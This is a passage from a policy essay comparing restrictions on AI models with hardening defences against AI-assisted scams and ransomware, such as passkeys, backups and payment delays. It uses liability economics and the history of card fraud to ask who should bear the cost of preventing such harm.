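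The wholesaler can keep a backup out of the gang's reach by disconnecting it from the network or by using storage that nobody can alter for a set period. The accounts that control the backups need separate logins, or an intruder who captures an administrator's password can delete everything. The wholesaler should also practise restoring its systems, because a company that discovers during an attack that recovery takes three weeks may decide to pay the ransom even though it has backups.

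Payment delays counter the urgency that scams depend on. If the retired teacher's bank holds her £6,000 until the next day, she has time to ring her grandson on his usual number, and the bank has time to investigate the receiving account. Banks can limit the inconvenience by holding only unusual payments, such as a large payment to a new recipient, but some people with a genuine emergency will still have to wait.

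A payee name check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. If the teacher enters the supposed lawyer's name and the account belongs to somebody else, her bank warns her before she sends the money. The check is better at exposing a false name than a false story, because the scammer may use an account whose name fits the story or tell her to ignore the warning.

### A passkey against a perfect lure

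Passkeys are the clearest example of how hardening can cancel an advantage that AI gives criminals. A passkey replaces a password, and a phone, computer or security key uses it on its owner's behalf.

Suppose the gang wants to get into the wholesaler's remote-access service and sends the bookkeeper an email that appears to come from the wholesaler's supplier. An AI model has written the email in flawless English, with a colleague's name and the details of a real order. She clicks the link in the email and sees an exact copy of the service's login page at a slightly different web address.

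If the service uses a password and a six-digit code, she types both into the false page. The gang's software passes them to the real service within seconds and logs in as her. Nothing ties the code to the page where she typed it, so NIST, the American standards agency, does not count typed codes as resistant to phishing. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about codes sent by text or email, codes generated by an app, and requests to approve a login on a phone.

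With a passkey, the login goes differently:

1. When she sets up the account, her device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that website. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the program that manages her passkeys.
2. When she logs in, the website sends a fresh random number. The browser passes it on, together with the web address of the page that is asking.
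3. The program looks for a key belonging to that address. If it finds one, it asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN and signs the number with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

On the fake page, the login fails at the third step because the address is wrong, so the program finds no matching key and signs nothing. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the technical standard behind passkeys, restricts each credential to the website it belongs to. Even if the bookkeeper is completely fooled and a caller using a clone of her manager's voice begs her to hurry, she has no code to read out.

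NIST's definition of phishing resistance likewise requires protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", however the attacker brought her to the false page. Suppose a clumsy email persuades 10 of the wholesaler's 200 employees to try to log in on the false page, and an AI-written one persuades 60. The gang could capture 60 accounts instead of 10 if employees log in with typed codes. If passkeys are the only way to log in, it captures none with either email. Staff training, by contrast, becomes less effective as the lures improve.

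Passkeys have limits. Sakimura (2025) describes a weakness in NIST's rules for adding a new login method. An attacker who has already broken into an account through a weaker method could register a stronger one of his own and take over the account. A company that introduces passkeys but keeps passwords as a fallback may therefore gain much less than it expects. A passkey also wouldn't help against a flaw in the remote-access program itself, or protect the teacher, who logs in to her real bank and sends the money herself.

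### Who has to act, and who pays

The history of passkeys also supports the most practical objection to hardening, that it needs many parties to act together. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026) dates the first version of the standard to March 2019. Device makers, browser companies and websites then all had to support it. In January 2025 the British NCSC still called passkeys promising but "not perfect", as SC Magazine UK (2026) recounts, and it did not begin recommending them wherever a service supports them until April 2026. This took seven years even though passkeys are also easier to use. NCSC cites Microsoft's finding that signing in takes 8 seconds with a passkey and 69 with a password and a second check.

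Seven years is far longer than any likely head start. But most of that time went into making passkeys work across devices and websites, and a company whose services already support them can switch much faster. A head start of a few months is useful mainly for installing existing defences. It is too short to invent new ones or replace a water company's control system, so that work has to begin before anyone knows which model will make it urgent.

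Governments have been slow to begin this work. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way American government operates. Resilience requires legislation, funding, early-warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and decades of added procedures and veto points have made this difficult. Restricting AI companies looks easier because the president can often do it alone. They write that it is also "morally satisfying" because it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk. Bernardi and colleagues add that even well-understood measures can stall when awareness is uneven or institutions are weak, and note that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

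This explanation is convincing, but it also counts against the policy that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. A government that has failed at routine coordination for decades may fail again during a six-month head start. They reply that restrictions would only postpone the problem, and that society needs to get better at ordinary policymaking to handle later technologies too. This is a good reason to start hardening now, but not to drop a working restriction before that hardening is done.

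Rescorla notes that many critical systems are underfunded and that important open-source projects survive on very small budgets. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, but a village water company may have no security staff to do it. CSIS therefore asks Congress to fund help for open-source developers, smaller businesses and local utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan would fund specialists to attack the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids with AI and report the weaknesses they find. They would also extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products.

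Some of this spending can help many weak targets at once. If the government with £10 million repairs a program that thousands of small organisations use, each one only has to install the update. Separating their networks would mean paying for the work thousands of times. Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that resilience is far less burdensome than a strict nonproliferation regime, but they give no figures, and they compare resilience with an expensive alternative. An additional safety classifier costs much less than strict nonproliferation, so each hardening measure should also be compared with that option.

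## The case for charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

A fair comparison between a safety classifier and a payment delay has to include what each costs and how much harm remains. Lawyers and economists who study accidents have made such comparisons since the 1970s, mainly for cars, factories and dangerous products. Their best-known proposal is to charge the cost of a harm to the party that can prevent it most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider, and let that party decide how to prevent it.

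### Calabresi's proposal

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi did much of the early work on this argument. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) measure efficiency by the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, where the lowest total is best. By this measure, a society can spend too much on prevention. If a bank spends £10 on checks for every £5 of fraud they stop, society would lose less by tolerating the fraud.

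Calabresi and Melamed start with a world where people know everything relevant and can bargain at no cost. The retired teacher could then pay the cloning company to check for consent whenever the check cost less than her expected loss, so the outcome would be efficient whoever the law charged. In the real world, she has never heard of the company, and it can't negotiate with every possible victim. Calabresi and Melamed would therefore charge the party that can avoid the cost most cheaply. If nobody knows which party that is, they would charge the one that can most easily correct the mistake by getting the right party to act. Unlike the teacher, for example, a bank deals with other banks every day and could demand better checks from them.

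The security engineer Ross Anderson applied this kind of reasoning to computers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), where he expects problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He had seen this in cash-machine fraud and in medical payment systems that protected patients' privacy badly because the insurers paying for them wanted the information. Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, gives diffuse liability for attacks as one reason the internet is insecure.

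In one of Anderson's examples, from early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. A computer's owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the traffic came from. The operators had not launched the attack, but they could press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. This proposal applies Calabresi and Melamed's fallback, since the operators could reach the computer owners far more cheaply than Amazon could. *Security Economics*, Anderson's later history of the field, reports that the EU has adopted studies of this kind as policy.

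People now make the same argument about AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a financial incentive for companies to find risks and build protections before they release a model. But it is often unclear whom to charge. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, describes a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the system could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the information, and the user could have checked it. The paper suggests that for deliberate misuse, the principle may favour charging the user. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) likewise argues that AI providers are unlikely to be the ones who can prevent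 their users' offences most cheaply.

In an AI-assisted scam, that user is the scammer, who could avoid the harm at no cost by staying honest. But he is often abroad, anonymous or unable to pay, so charging him achieves little, and the practical choice is among the other parties.

### Adding up the costs

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, expresses the goal as a formula. Suppose an AI provider spends x on prevention and the target spends y. The chance of harm, p(x,y), falls as either of them spends more, and the harm causes a loss L. Society should choose x and y to make this total as small as possible:

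x + y + p(x,y)L

Both x and y should include inconvenience, such as when a classifier blocks an honest request or a bank delays a genuine payment. In a scam, the bank's spending counts as part of y because the bank acts on the victim's side.

In an invented example, scammers who all use one provider's model have a 0.20 chance of causing a loss of 100, which could be in thousands of pounds. If nobody does anything to prevent it, the expected loss is 0.20 × 100 = 20.

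The bank could introduce a control, such as a delay on unusual payments, at a cost of 4. If the control cuts the chance of harm to 0.08, the total cost, including expected harm, is 4 + 8 = 12.

Alternatively, the provider could spend 7 on a block that cuts the chance of harm through its own model to 0.04. If the blocked scammers all gave up, the total would be 7 + 4 = 11, and the provider would be the least-cost avoider by a narrow margin. But some of them will try another model. The block removes 0.16 from the original chance of harm. If a share d of the blocked scammers succeed with another model, they add back 0.16d, at a cost of 16d, so the total is 11 + 16d.

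If the law charges the provider only for harm done with its own model, the provider pays 20 without the block and 11 with it, so it blocks whatever d is. The total cost to society with the block is 11 + 16d, which is less than the 20 from doing nothing only if d is below 0.5625, and less than the 12 from the bank control only if d is below 0.0625. If half the blocked scammers succeed elsewhere, the block saves society 1, while the bank control would have saved 8. If four-fifths of them do, the total rises to 23.8, and society is worse off than if nobody had acted, even though the provider still pays only 11.

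A court can't easily fix this by making the provider pay for the displaced losses too, because the provider would then be paying for crimes committed with another company's model. Placing the same duty on every company that hosts a comparable model would lower d, but it wouldn't affect scammers who run an open-weight model themselves.

The example favours the bank control because it assumes no displacement from the bank. If a quarter of the scams the bank stopped succeeded through another bank, the control's total would be 15 instead of 12, and the provider's block would be the better choice for any d below 0.25. Anyone comparing the two measures therefore needs to know how easily criminals can switch both banks and models.

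### Strict liability and negligence

The law can charge a provider in two main ways. Under strict liability, the provider pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Suppose, for simplicity, that no scammers switch models. A strictly liable provider pays 7 for the block and 4 for the remaining harm. If the courts treat the block as the required standard, a provider under a negligence rule pays only the 7, and the victims bear the 4. The provider installs the block under either rule, because it would otherwise owe 20.

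Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence both produce the right level of care if the courts set the standard correctly. A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while one applying negligence also has to work out what a classifier costs, how many scams it would have stopped and whether the provider ran it properly. The well-known American test named after Judge Learned Hand treats a party as careless if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the harm expected without it. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued instead for a form of strict liability based on the least-cost avoider.

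Courts also can't observe some precautions, such as how attentively a provider's staff review suspicious accounts. A negligence standard can't include them, but a strictly liable provider still has a reason to take them.

The choice of rule also affects how many people use a risky product, a point Shavell's survey traces to his *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a careful voice-cloning company doesn't have to pay for the 4 of harm that remains, so it sells more than it would under strict liability, which adds the 4 to the price. Shavell (2018) criticises courts for reserving strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. He calls the second requirement a serious mistake because it exempts widespread dangerous activities. That exemption would probably cover popular AI models.

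*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because general-purpose models benefit people who never pay the developer. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that society would be better off having. A court applying negligence can consider these wider benefits when it decides how much care to require.

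Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which weakens the argument that Axios reports. A provider that tests its model and finds that it can write exploits has created evidence that a future victim could use in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI also needs regulation before any harm occurs, with officials or independent experts making sure that developers look for risks. This concern is a good reason not to rely on liability alone for unfamiliar dangers, but it applies less to banks facing ordinary scams, because customers report their losses whether or not the bank investigates.

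### When two parties can each reduce the harm

The idea of a single least-cost avoider depends on either party being able to prevent the accident alone, as Shavell points out in a footnote. If so, only the party that can do so at lower cost should act. Often, though, each party can remove part of the risk, and the total cost is lowest when both make some effort.

Suppose that ransomware has a 10% chance each year of costing the wholesaler £1 million, an expected loss of £100,000. The maker of the remote-access program could cut the chance to 6% by spending £12,000 on a better search for flaws, counting only this customer's share of the cost. Spending and expected loss would then total £72,000. If the wholesaler instead spent £10,000 on installing fixes faster, the chance would fall to 5% and the total would be £60,000. If both acted, the chance would fall to 3% and the total to £52,000. The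 wholesaler is the least-cost avoider, but society still does better if the software maker acts too.

Whether both of them act depends on the rule:

| Who pays for the attack | Who takes precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler | Wholesaler only | £60,000 |
| The software maker, always | Software maker only | £72,000 |
| Each pays half | Wholesaler only | £60,000 |
| The software maker, if it was negligent | Both | £52,000 |
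| The software maker, unless the wholesaler was negligent | Both | £52,000 |

If the software maker always pays, the wholesaler has no reason to spend anything on prevention, because it gets all its money back. Splitting the loss weakens both parties' incentives. Once the wholesaler has acted, a better search for flaws would cost the software maker £12,000 and reduce the expected loss by £20,000. The software maker would save only half of that, or £10,000, so the search would not be worth its while. Shavell finds the same weakness when two parties who jointly cause an accident share the loss.

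The negligence rule works because each party faces a large loss if it fails to act. The software maker spends £12,000 to avoid paying for the whole attack. The wholesaler then has to bear any loss itself, so it spends £10,000 to reduce the risk. Strict liability works equally well if it includes a defence of contributory negligence, under which the wholesaler loses its compensation if it has been careless.

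These results assume that the courts know what each party should have done. Shavell also proves that no liability rule based only on care can make both sides choose the right levels of both care and risky activity. If the software maker paid the state for the harm and the wholesaler bore its own loss, both would have the right incentives, but the wholesaler would receive no compensation.

Charging a party is useful only if it changes what somebody does. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a theoretical model of false AI output and conclude that holding businesses liable for the AI systems they operate can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems. The same reasoning applies to banks. If refunds cost a bank less than any effective control, making it pay will compensate victims but won't stop many scams.

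### Weakest links and best shots

Many systems have far more than two defenders. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three ways their efforts can combine.

In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when several companies search the same open-source program for flaws. Varian shows that the party with the most to gain for each pound it spends does all the work while the others free-ride, even if another party could do it more cheaply. For example, a hospital group that depends on the program might pay for the search, although a software company with less at stake could do it for a third of the price. Charging the software company for everyone else's losses would correct this. Varian accepts the least-cost-avoider rule here, but cites Shavell's point that the rule holds only in rather special circumstances.

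The security of a best-shot system depends on the greatest single effort. If one company finds a flaw and publishes a patch, everyone who installs it benefits, however little the others did. Only one party needs to make the effort, so it should be the one that can do so at the lowest cost. Varian's results here are the same as for total effort.

A weakest-link system is only as secure as its least careful member. The linked networks of the British schools that Baciu described come close to this, because an intruder could use one to reach the others. A school gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful one, and if security costs some schools more than others, the system tends to become less reliable as more join. Strict liability fails here because a school that expects full compensation has no reason to take precautions. Varian shows that a negligence standard can work, because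 a school that must either meet the standard or pay for the others' losses does best by meeting it, as long as the others do.

Some measures work only if several parties act. In a payee name check, the sending bank has to ask for the name on an account and the receiving bank has to supply it. Neither bank can run the check alone, so neither is the least-cost avoider, and a regulator has to place a duty on both.

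Restrictions on AI models resemble a weakest-link system when criminals can choose among several capable models, because the restrictions' success then depends heavily on the most permissive model. This is why d matters so much in the scam example. Hardening has weak links too, such as one forgotten account inside a company, but one company's security doesn't depend on another's in the same way. The wholesaler's backups still work if its competitor has none, although the gang may attack the competitor instead.

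Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it stands to gain. If effort is cheaper for the defender, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is cheaper for the attacker, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacks continue anyway. An AI model that makes attacks cheaper can therefore lead criminals to attack a target that used to deter them. Restrictions counter this by raising the attacker's costs, and AI tools that find and repair flaws do so by lowering the defender's. Varian's model gives no general reason to prefer either approach.

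### Poverty, proof and careless victims

Liability gives a weaker incentive to a party that cannot pay the full damages, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the provider in the scam example has assets of only 40 and no scammers switch models. Under strict liability, it can lose at most 40, so it expects to pay 0.20 × 40 = 8 without the block and 7 + 0.04 × 40 = 8.6 with it. It therefore does not install the block. Under negligence, the block frees it from liability, so it installs the block and pays 7 instead of 8. A sufficiently poor company would not install the block under either rule. The problem arises with small voice-cloning firms, and is more serious with somebody who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and gives it away. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, and liability for a richer party that has some control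 over the poorer one. The richer party might be a company that rents computers to a cloning service.

Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. Baciu could not tell which model the schools' intruder had used, and a court would have the same difficulty. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause. If three companies each supply a third of the models that scammers use, and nothing else distinguishes them, none of them pays. A court could instead charge each company for a third of the losses. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentives if the court knows how likely each company was to have caused the harm. But if the court relies on market share alone, a company with excellent safeguards pays as much as an equally large one with none. When victims can trace only some cases, higher damages can help. A provider that victims identify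 in only one case in four could pay four times the loss in that case. A bank is easier to charge because its records show that the payment passed through it.

A company has less incentive to prevent losses that fall on others, even when the cause is clear. Clean backups get the wholesaler running again, but they don't protect its employees if the gang publishes the payroll files. A wholesaler that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting those files. Making it compensate the employees would lead it to count their losses too.

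Moral hazard is people's tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss and can't see how careful they were. If the teacher knows that her bank will refund any scam, she has less reason to ring her grandson before she pays. In Shavell's basic model, a fully compensated victim takes no care. Real victims still have reasons to be careful, since a refund doesn't make up for the fright or the weeks of waiting. Insurers often limit moral hazard by covering only part of a loss, and a refund rule could do the same. How much this would help depends on how well the victim could have protected herself. If a cloned voice would fool almost anyone, making her pay part of the loss punishes her without preventing much fraud.

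Legal disputes are expensive too, and Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. The teacher would be foolish to sue an AI company over £6,000 if she first had to establish which model produced the voice and what safeguards its provider should have used. A fixed rule that makes a bank refund her avoids most of these questions, so it may be the better choice even if the AI company could have prevented the scam slightly more cheaply.

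Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one reason for deciding who should bear a cost, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. A family code word costs nothing, so if it worked reliably, the teacher might be the least-cost avoider. A society could still make a bank bear the £6,000 loss because, unlike her, the bank can spread it over millions of customers.

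## What happened when card fraud losses moved between banks and shops

A bank that is made to bear a loss still decides how to respond. Cash machines gave an early indication of how banks behave, because from the 1980s the United States and Britain treated the same complaint in opposite ways.

### Disputed withdrawals in Britain and the United States

In 1980, Dorothy Judd told a New York court that she had not made several cash withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Citibank insisted that she had. The judge held that a bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because a customer has no way to find a fault in them. Afterwards, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud.

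British banks maintained that nobody could withdraw money without the customer's card and PIN. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One police constable reported six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he did not recall making. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception, and a court convicted him even though it emerged at the trial that the bank had investigated none of at least 150 other disputed transactions. Anderson (2015) recalls in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* that 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. According to *Security Protocols and Evidence*, Barclays told the EU as late as 2002 that its contracts made the bank's own records conclusive except for obvious errors.

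False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted that American-style refunds would bring a huge number of them. This suggests that refunding withdrawals customers deny making creates little moral hazard, but it is weaker evidence about refunding payments that a scammer has persuaded them to make.

American banks, which had to pay for fraud, bought less security equipment than British banks. British banks used hardware security modules, each essentially a computer in a safe, to hide PINs from their own programmers. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, and in riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles they used cameras at cash machines to settle disputes. Anderson concludes that British banks wanted the modules mainly so they could cite them when disputing customers' claims.

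The modules were also poorly suited to the crimes being committed. Anderson reports in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that clever technical attacks were rare. In a shorter version of the paper, he names the three main causes of disputed withdrawals as program errors, cards stolen from the post and theft by bank staff. Staff theft was harder to detect because the banks refused to believe customers. Most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, and banks took this as proof that the customer had been careless, but theft by staff at the local branch would have produced the same pattern.

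According to Anderson, American banks spent less on security than European banks, but they spent the money more effectively and suffered much less fraud. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard at the banks. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless.

The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Anderson gives no fraud totals for either country, and he did much of his research as an expert for the customers who were suing. The countries may also have differed in ways unrelated to the burden of proof. But official British figures were unreliable. A government minister said in 1992 that errors affected about one withdrawal in 1.5 million. During the litigation, the banks' side revised this in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed one in 10,000.

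### The American chip-card rule

A later American rule moved losses between two kinds of business instead of between a bank and its customer. Until 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud in shops. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard wanted to replace magnetic stripes with chips, which required issuers to send out new cards and shops to install new terminals. Governments in many other countries had encouraged or ordered this change, but the American networks used a liability shift, a change in who pays for fraud.

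From 1 October 2015, a shop had to pay for a purchase made with a counterfeit card if the real card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read chips. Otherwise the loss generally stayed with the issuer. The U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding Fraud Liability for EMV Contact and Contactless Transactions in the U.S* (2019) summarises the principle that the loss falls on the party with the weaker technology, or on the issuer if the two are equal. The rule works like a negligence rule with one fixed standard of care.

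In skimming, a criminal hides a reader in a shop's card slot and records the magnetic stripe of a customer's card. The stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so he can write it onto a blank card and buy a television. A chip uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each purchase, and the issuer checks the code. A recorded code won't work for a later purchase, and the criminal can't copy the key because it stays inside the chip.

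A chip does not stop a criminal who steals the card itself, because the chip is genuine and produces valid codes. A PIN addresses this problem, since in theory only the cardholder knows it. Many countries therefore introduced chips and PINs together. In the United States, credit cards required a signature or nothing, and debit cards required a PIN only on some networks.

### What the rule did to shops

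When a cardholder reports a purchase she did not make, the card issuer can take the money back from the shop if the card network's rules make the shop responsible. This is called a chargeback, and the shop can contest it. For *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (2018), Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas collected chargeback data from companies that process payments for shops. They compared the year beginning October 2013 with the first year of the new rule, for Visa and Mastercard purchases authorised without a PIN.

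Shops' losses from in-store fraud rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points, or from about $1 to almost $7 on every $10,000 of sales. The overall fraud rate on magnetic-stripe purchases did not rise in the same period, so most of the increase was money that card issuers would previously have lost.

In that first year, shops lost 9.24 basis points on stripe purchases and only 0.02 on purchases where a terminal read a chip. The gap comes mostly from the liability rule, since issuers pay for nearly all fraud on chip purchases. The study also cites Federal Reserve estimates for 2016, which are a better guide to how well chips work because they count everyone's losses. In-person debit card fraud was 2.71 basis points on chip purchases and 5.86 on stripe purchases. For credit cards, it was 12.2 and 16.0. Chips therefore seem to reduce fraud, though by much less than the chargeback figures suggest, and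 some of the difference between chip and stripe fraud may come from the kinds of shops that had chip terminals.

Shops with more to lose generally switched sooner. Department stores lost 25.43 basis points on magnetic-stripe purchases, food and drug stores 12.56, and restaurants only 2.99. By value, chips accounted for 32% of in-store purchases at department stores, 46% at food and drug stores and 13% at restaurants. This is consistent with liability theory, but large chains may also have had their terminals certified sooner, and a new terminal could not process chip cards until it was certified. Some smaller shops bought terminals in time but still had to pay for fraud while they waited for certification, and could do nothing more to avoid it. Visa eventually offered some relief, such as ending chargebacks for counterfeit purchases under $25.

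Petrol stations provide evidence that criminals moved to weaker targets. The 2015 rule did not apply to them because the networks had given them until October 2020 to install chip readers, but their fraud losses rose from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points. Hayashi and colleagues infer that criminals were working harder to exploit magnetic stripes while they still could.

### Fraud in shops after the rule

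*Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) follows debit cards over a longer period. Chip purchases grew from less than 5% of in-store debit purchases in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The deadline probably sped this up, although some shops would have switched without it.

The effect on fraud depended on the network. Dual-message networks, including Visa and Mastercard, send one message to authorise a purchase and another to settle it, and traditionally relied on signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR and Pulse, do both with one message. They grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally require a PIN. The table shows the value of counterfeit-card fraud as a share of in-store debit purchases. The 2023 figures come from Hayashi (2026), *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*.

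| Counterfeit fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-message networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Single-message networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

In 2017, the rule appeared to be working on the dual-message networks and failing on the others. By 2021, the opposite appeared to be true. Fraud with lost or stolen cards also grew on dual-message networks, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021 and 4.8 in 2023. Total in-store fraud on these networks, including some smaller categories, rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021, then fell to 14.2.

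One likely reason counterfeit fraud rose after 2017 is that chip cards still have magnetic stripes. A criminal can put skimmed data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may read the stripe instead and accept the purchase. FICO, an analytics company, recorded a large increase in skimmed cards in 2022 and 2023. Hayashi suspects that the increase began earlier, which would help explain the rise after 2017.

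Missing PINs are the other likely reason. Dual-message networks paired the chip with a signature and then dropped the signature requirement in 2018, so a thief could often use a stolen card without an identity check. On single-message networks, where most purchases still need a PIN, lost-or-stolen fraud rose only from 1.1 to 1.6 basis points by 2017 and then stayed level until 2021. Some of these networks have begun allowing small purchases without a PIN, which may have contributed to the increase in their in-store fraud since then.

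Both kinds of network switched to chips in the same country and the same years, so the difference between them is good evidence for the value of PINs, although people may use the networks in different shops and for different purchases. Hayashi's data come from large issuers, which account for more than two-thirds of debit spending, and leave out credit cards. To estimate some of the figures, she assumed that these issuers' customers split their spending between shops and the internet as other cardholders do, and that all fraud with lost or stolen cards happened in person. She also can't observe how much fraud there would have been without chips, so a flat or rising fraud rate doesn't prove that chips achieved nothing.

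Other countries had much lower fraud rates than America. In 2021, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 basis points in both France and Australia, and lost-or-stolen fraud was below 1. By 2023, all in-store card fraud was 1.0 basis point in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area, compared with 14.2 on America's dual-message networks and 5.1 on its single-message ones. The foreign figures include credit cards, so the comparison is rough, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. France had finished introducing chips and PINs by the end of 2006, and almost every in-store purchase in western Europe now uses a chip. Hayashi (2019) suggests that weaker safeguards and different kinds of purchases may both contribute to America's higher fraud rate.

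### Who ended up paying

On dual-message networks in 2021, in-store fraud cost shops 7.9 basis points, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. Overall fraud had risen since 2015, but issuers' loss rate had fallen because shops were paying for more of the fraud.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* report, which covers both in-store and online fraud, puts total losses at $7.80 per $10,000 of spending in 2011 and $17.60 in 2023. Over the same period, issuers' share of those losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. Issuers' losses therefore barely changed, going from about $4.70 per $10,000 to $5.00, while shops' losses rose from about $3.00 to $8.80. The 2015 rule is only one cause of that increase, because shops usually pay for online fraud and people now buy much more online.

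Shops may also be paying for fraud through the fees on debit purchases. The Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group for shops, argues in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* that shops prepay for expected fraud through these fees. The argument has some basis, because the legal cap on large issuers' fees includes 5 basis points, which the Federal Reserve based on issuers' fraud losses. The Federal Register's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023) acknowledges that those losses have since fallen on the measure used for the cap. If a loss moves to shops and the fee stays the same, issuers keep an allowance for fraud that they no longer pay for.

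Cardholders' losses grew fastest, from about 14 cents per $10,000 in 2011 to $3.80 in 2023, though no rule moved these losses to them. American law limits a customer's loss to $50 if she reports a missing card within two business days of noticing, and to $500 if she is slower, but she can lose more if she does not report a fraudulent purchase on her statement for over 60 days. Hayashi suggests that customers may have become more careless about reporting or issuers stricter about refunds, and says the cause needs further research. If issuers have become stricter, they have moved part of the burden back to customers through their decisions on individual claims, much as happened in the British cash-machine disputes.

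### The move to online fraud

A chip can't protect an online purchase, because the buyer types in the card number and no terminal reads the chip. In many countries that adopted chips during the 2000s, online fraud rates rose sharply right after, as criminals looked for an easier place to use stolen card details. This is the best evidence that fraud moved from shops to the internet, but online shopping was also growing and changing at the time.

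The American evidence leaves room for some displacement, but not for a surge like those abroad. In a 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi finds that the online fraud rate for debit cards on dual-message networks rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect, and then by less than 2 basis points in the next two years. On single-message networks, the rate rose from 2.1 to 8.5 basis points before the rule and by less than 3 in the two years after it. Another set of Federal Reserve estimates, cited in the 2018 study, shows a faster increase for all debit cards, from 14.7 basis points in 2015 to 17.8 in 2016.

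Hayashi offers two explanations. Criminals may have had little reason to move online because they could still use copied and stolen cards in shops. Alternatively, American shops and banks may have been better prepared, since online shopping was already large by 2015 and they had adopted tools to detect fraud. The first explanation would mean that a more effective chip programme would have pushed more crime online, while the second would mean that hardening the alternative target in advance can limit how much crime moves there. Both may be partly true.

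The amount stolen can also rise sharply while the loss rate stays steady. Online debit purchases on dual-message networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so losses would have grown fivefold even at the same rate. The rate has since risen again. Between 2021 and 2023, it increased by more than 10 basis points on single-message networks, although these handle only 5% of online debit spending.

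Online shops generally pay for fraud, but liability shifts to the issuer if the shop used 3D Secure, a system that prompts the buyer for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time password or a fingerprint. Shops in Australia, Britain and the EU use it widely, but American shops use it much less. Avoiding liability evidently does not always persuade shops to use the system, perhaps because an extra step at checkout can drive away honest customers.

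### Rewarding equipment or results

The 2015 rule rewarded shops for installing chip terminals, whether or not fraud fell. Once a shop has one, the issuer generally pays for counterfeit purchases, even when the terminal falls back to the magnetic stripe. The shop then has little reason to turn away a customer whose chip doesn't work. The issuer could refuse such purchases, but it would also turn away customers whose chips had worn out. The networks decide whether a debit purchase needs a PIN, but they are not among the three parties that share the losses.

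When a rule names the required equipment, shopkeepers know exactly what to buy, and nobody has to investigate how a criminal obtained a card or whether the shop's staff were careful enough. A broader duty to refund losses, like the one American banks faced over cash machines, is more demanding but leaves the bank free to choose cheaper measures. It also gives the bank a reason to keep looking for weaknesses after it has bought the first device. British banks had no such duty when they bought their security modules, and could use the modules to argue against paying refunds.

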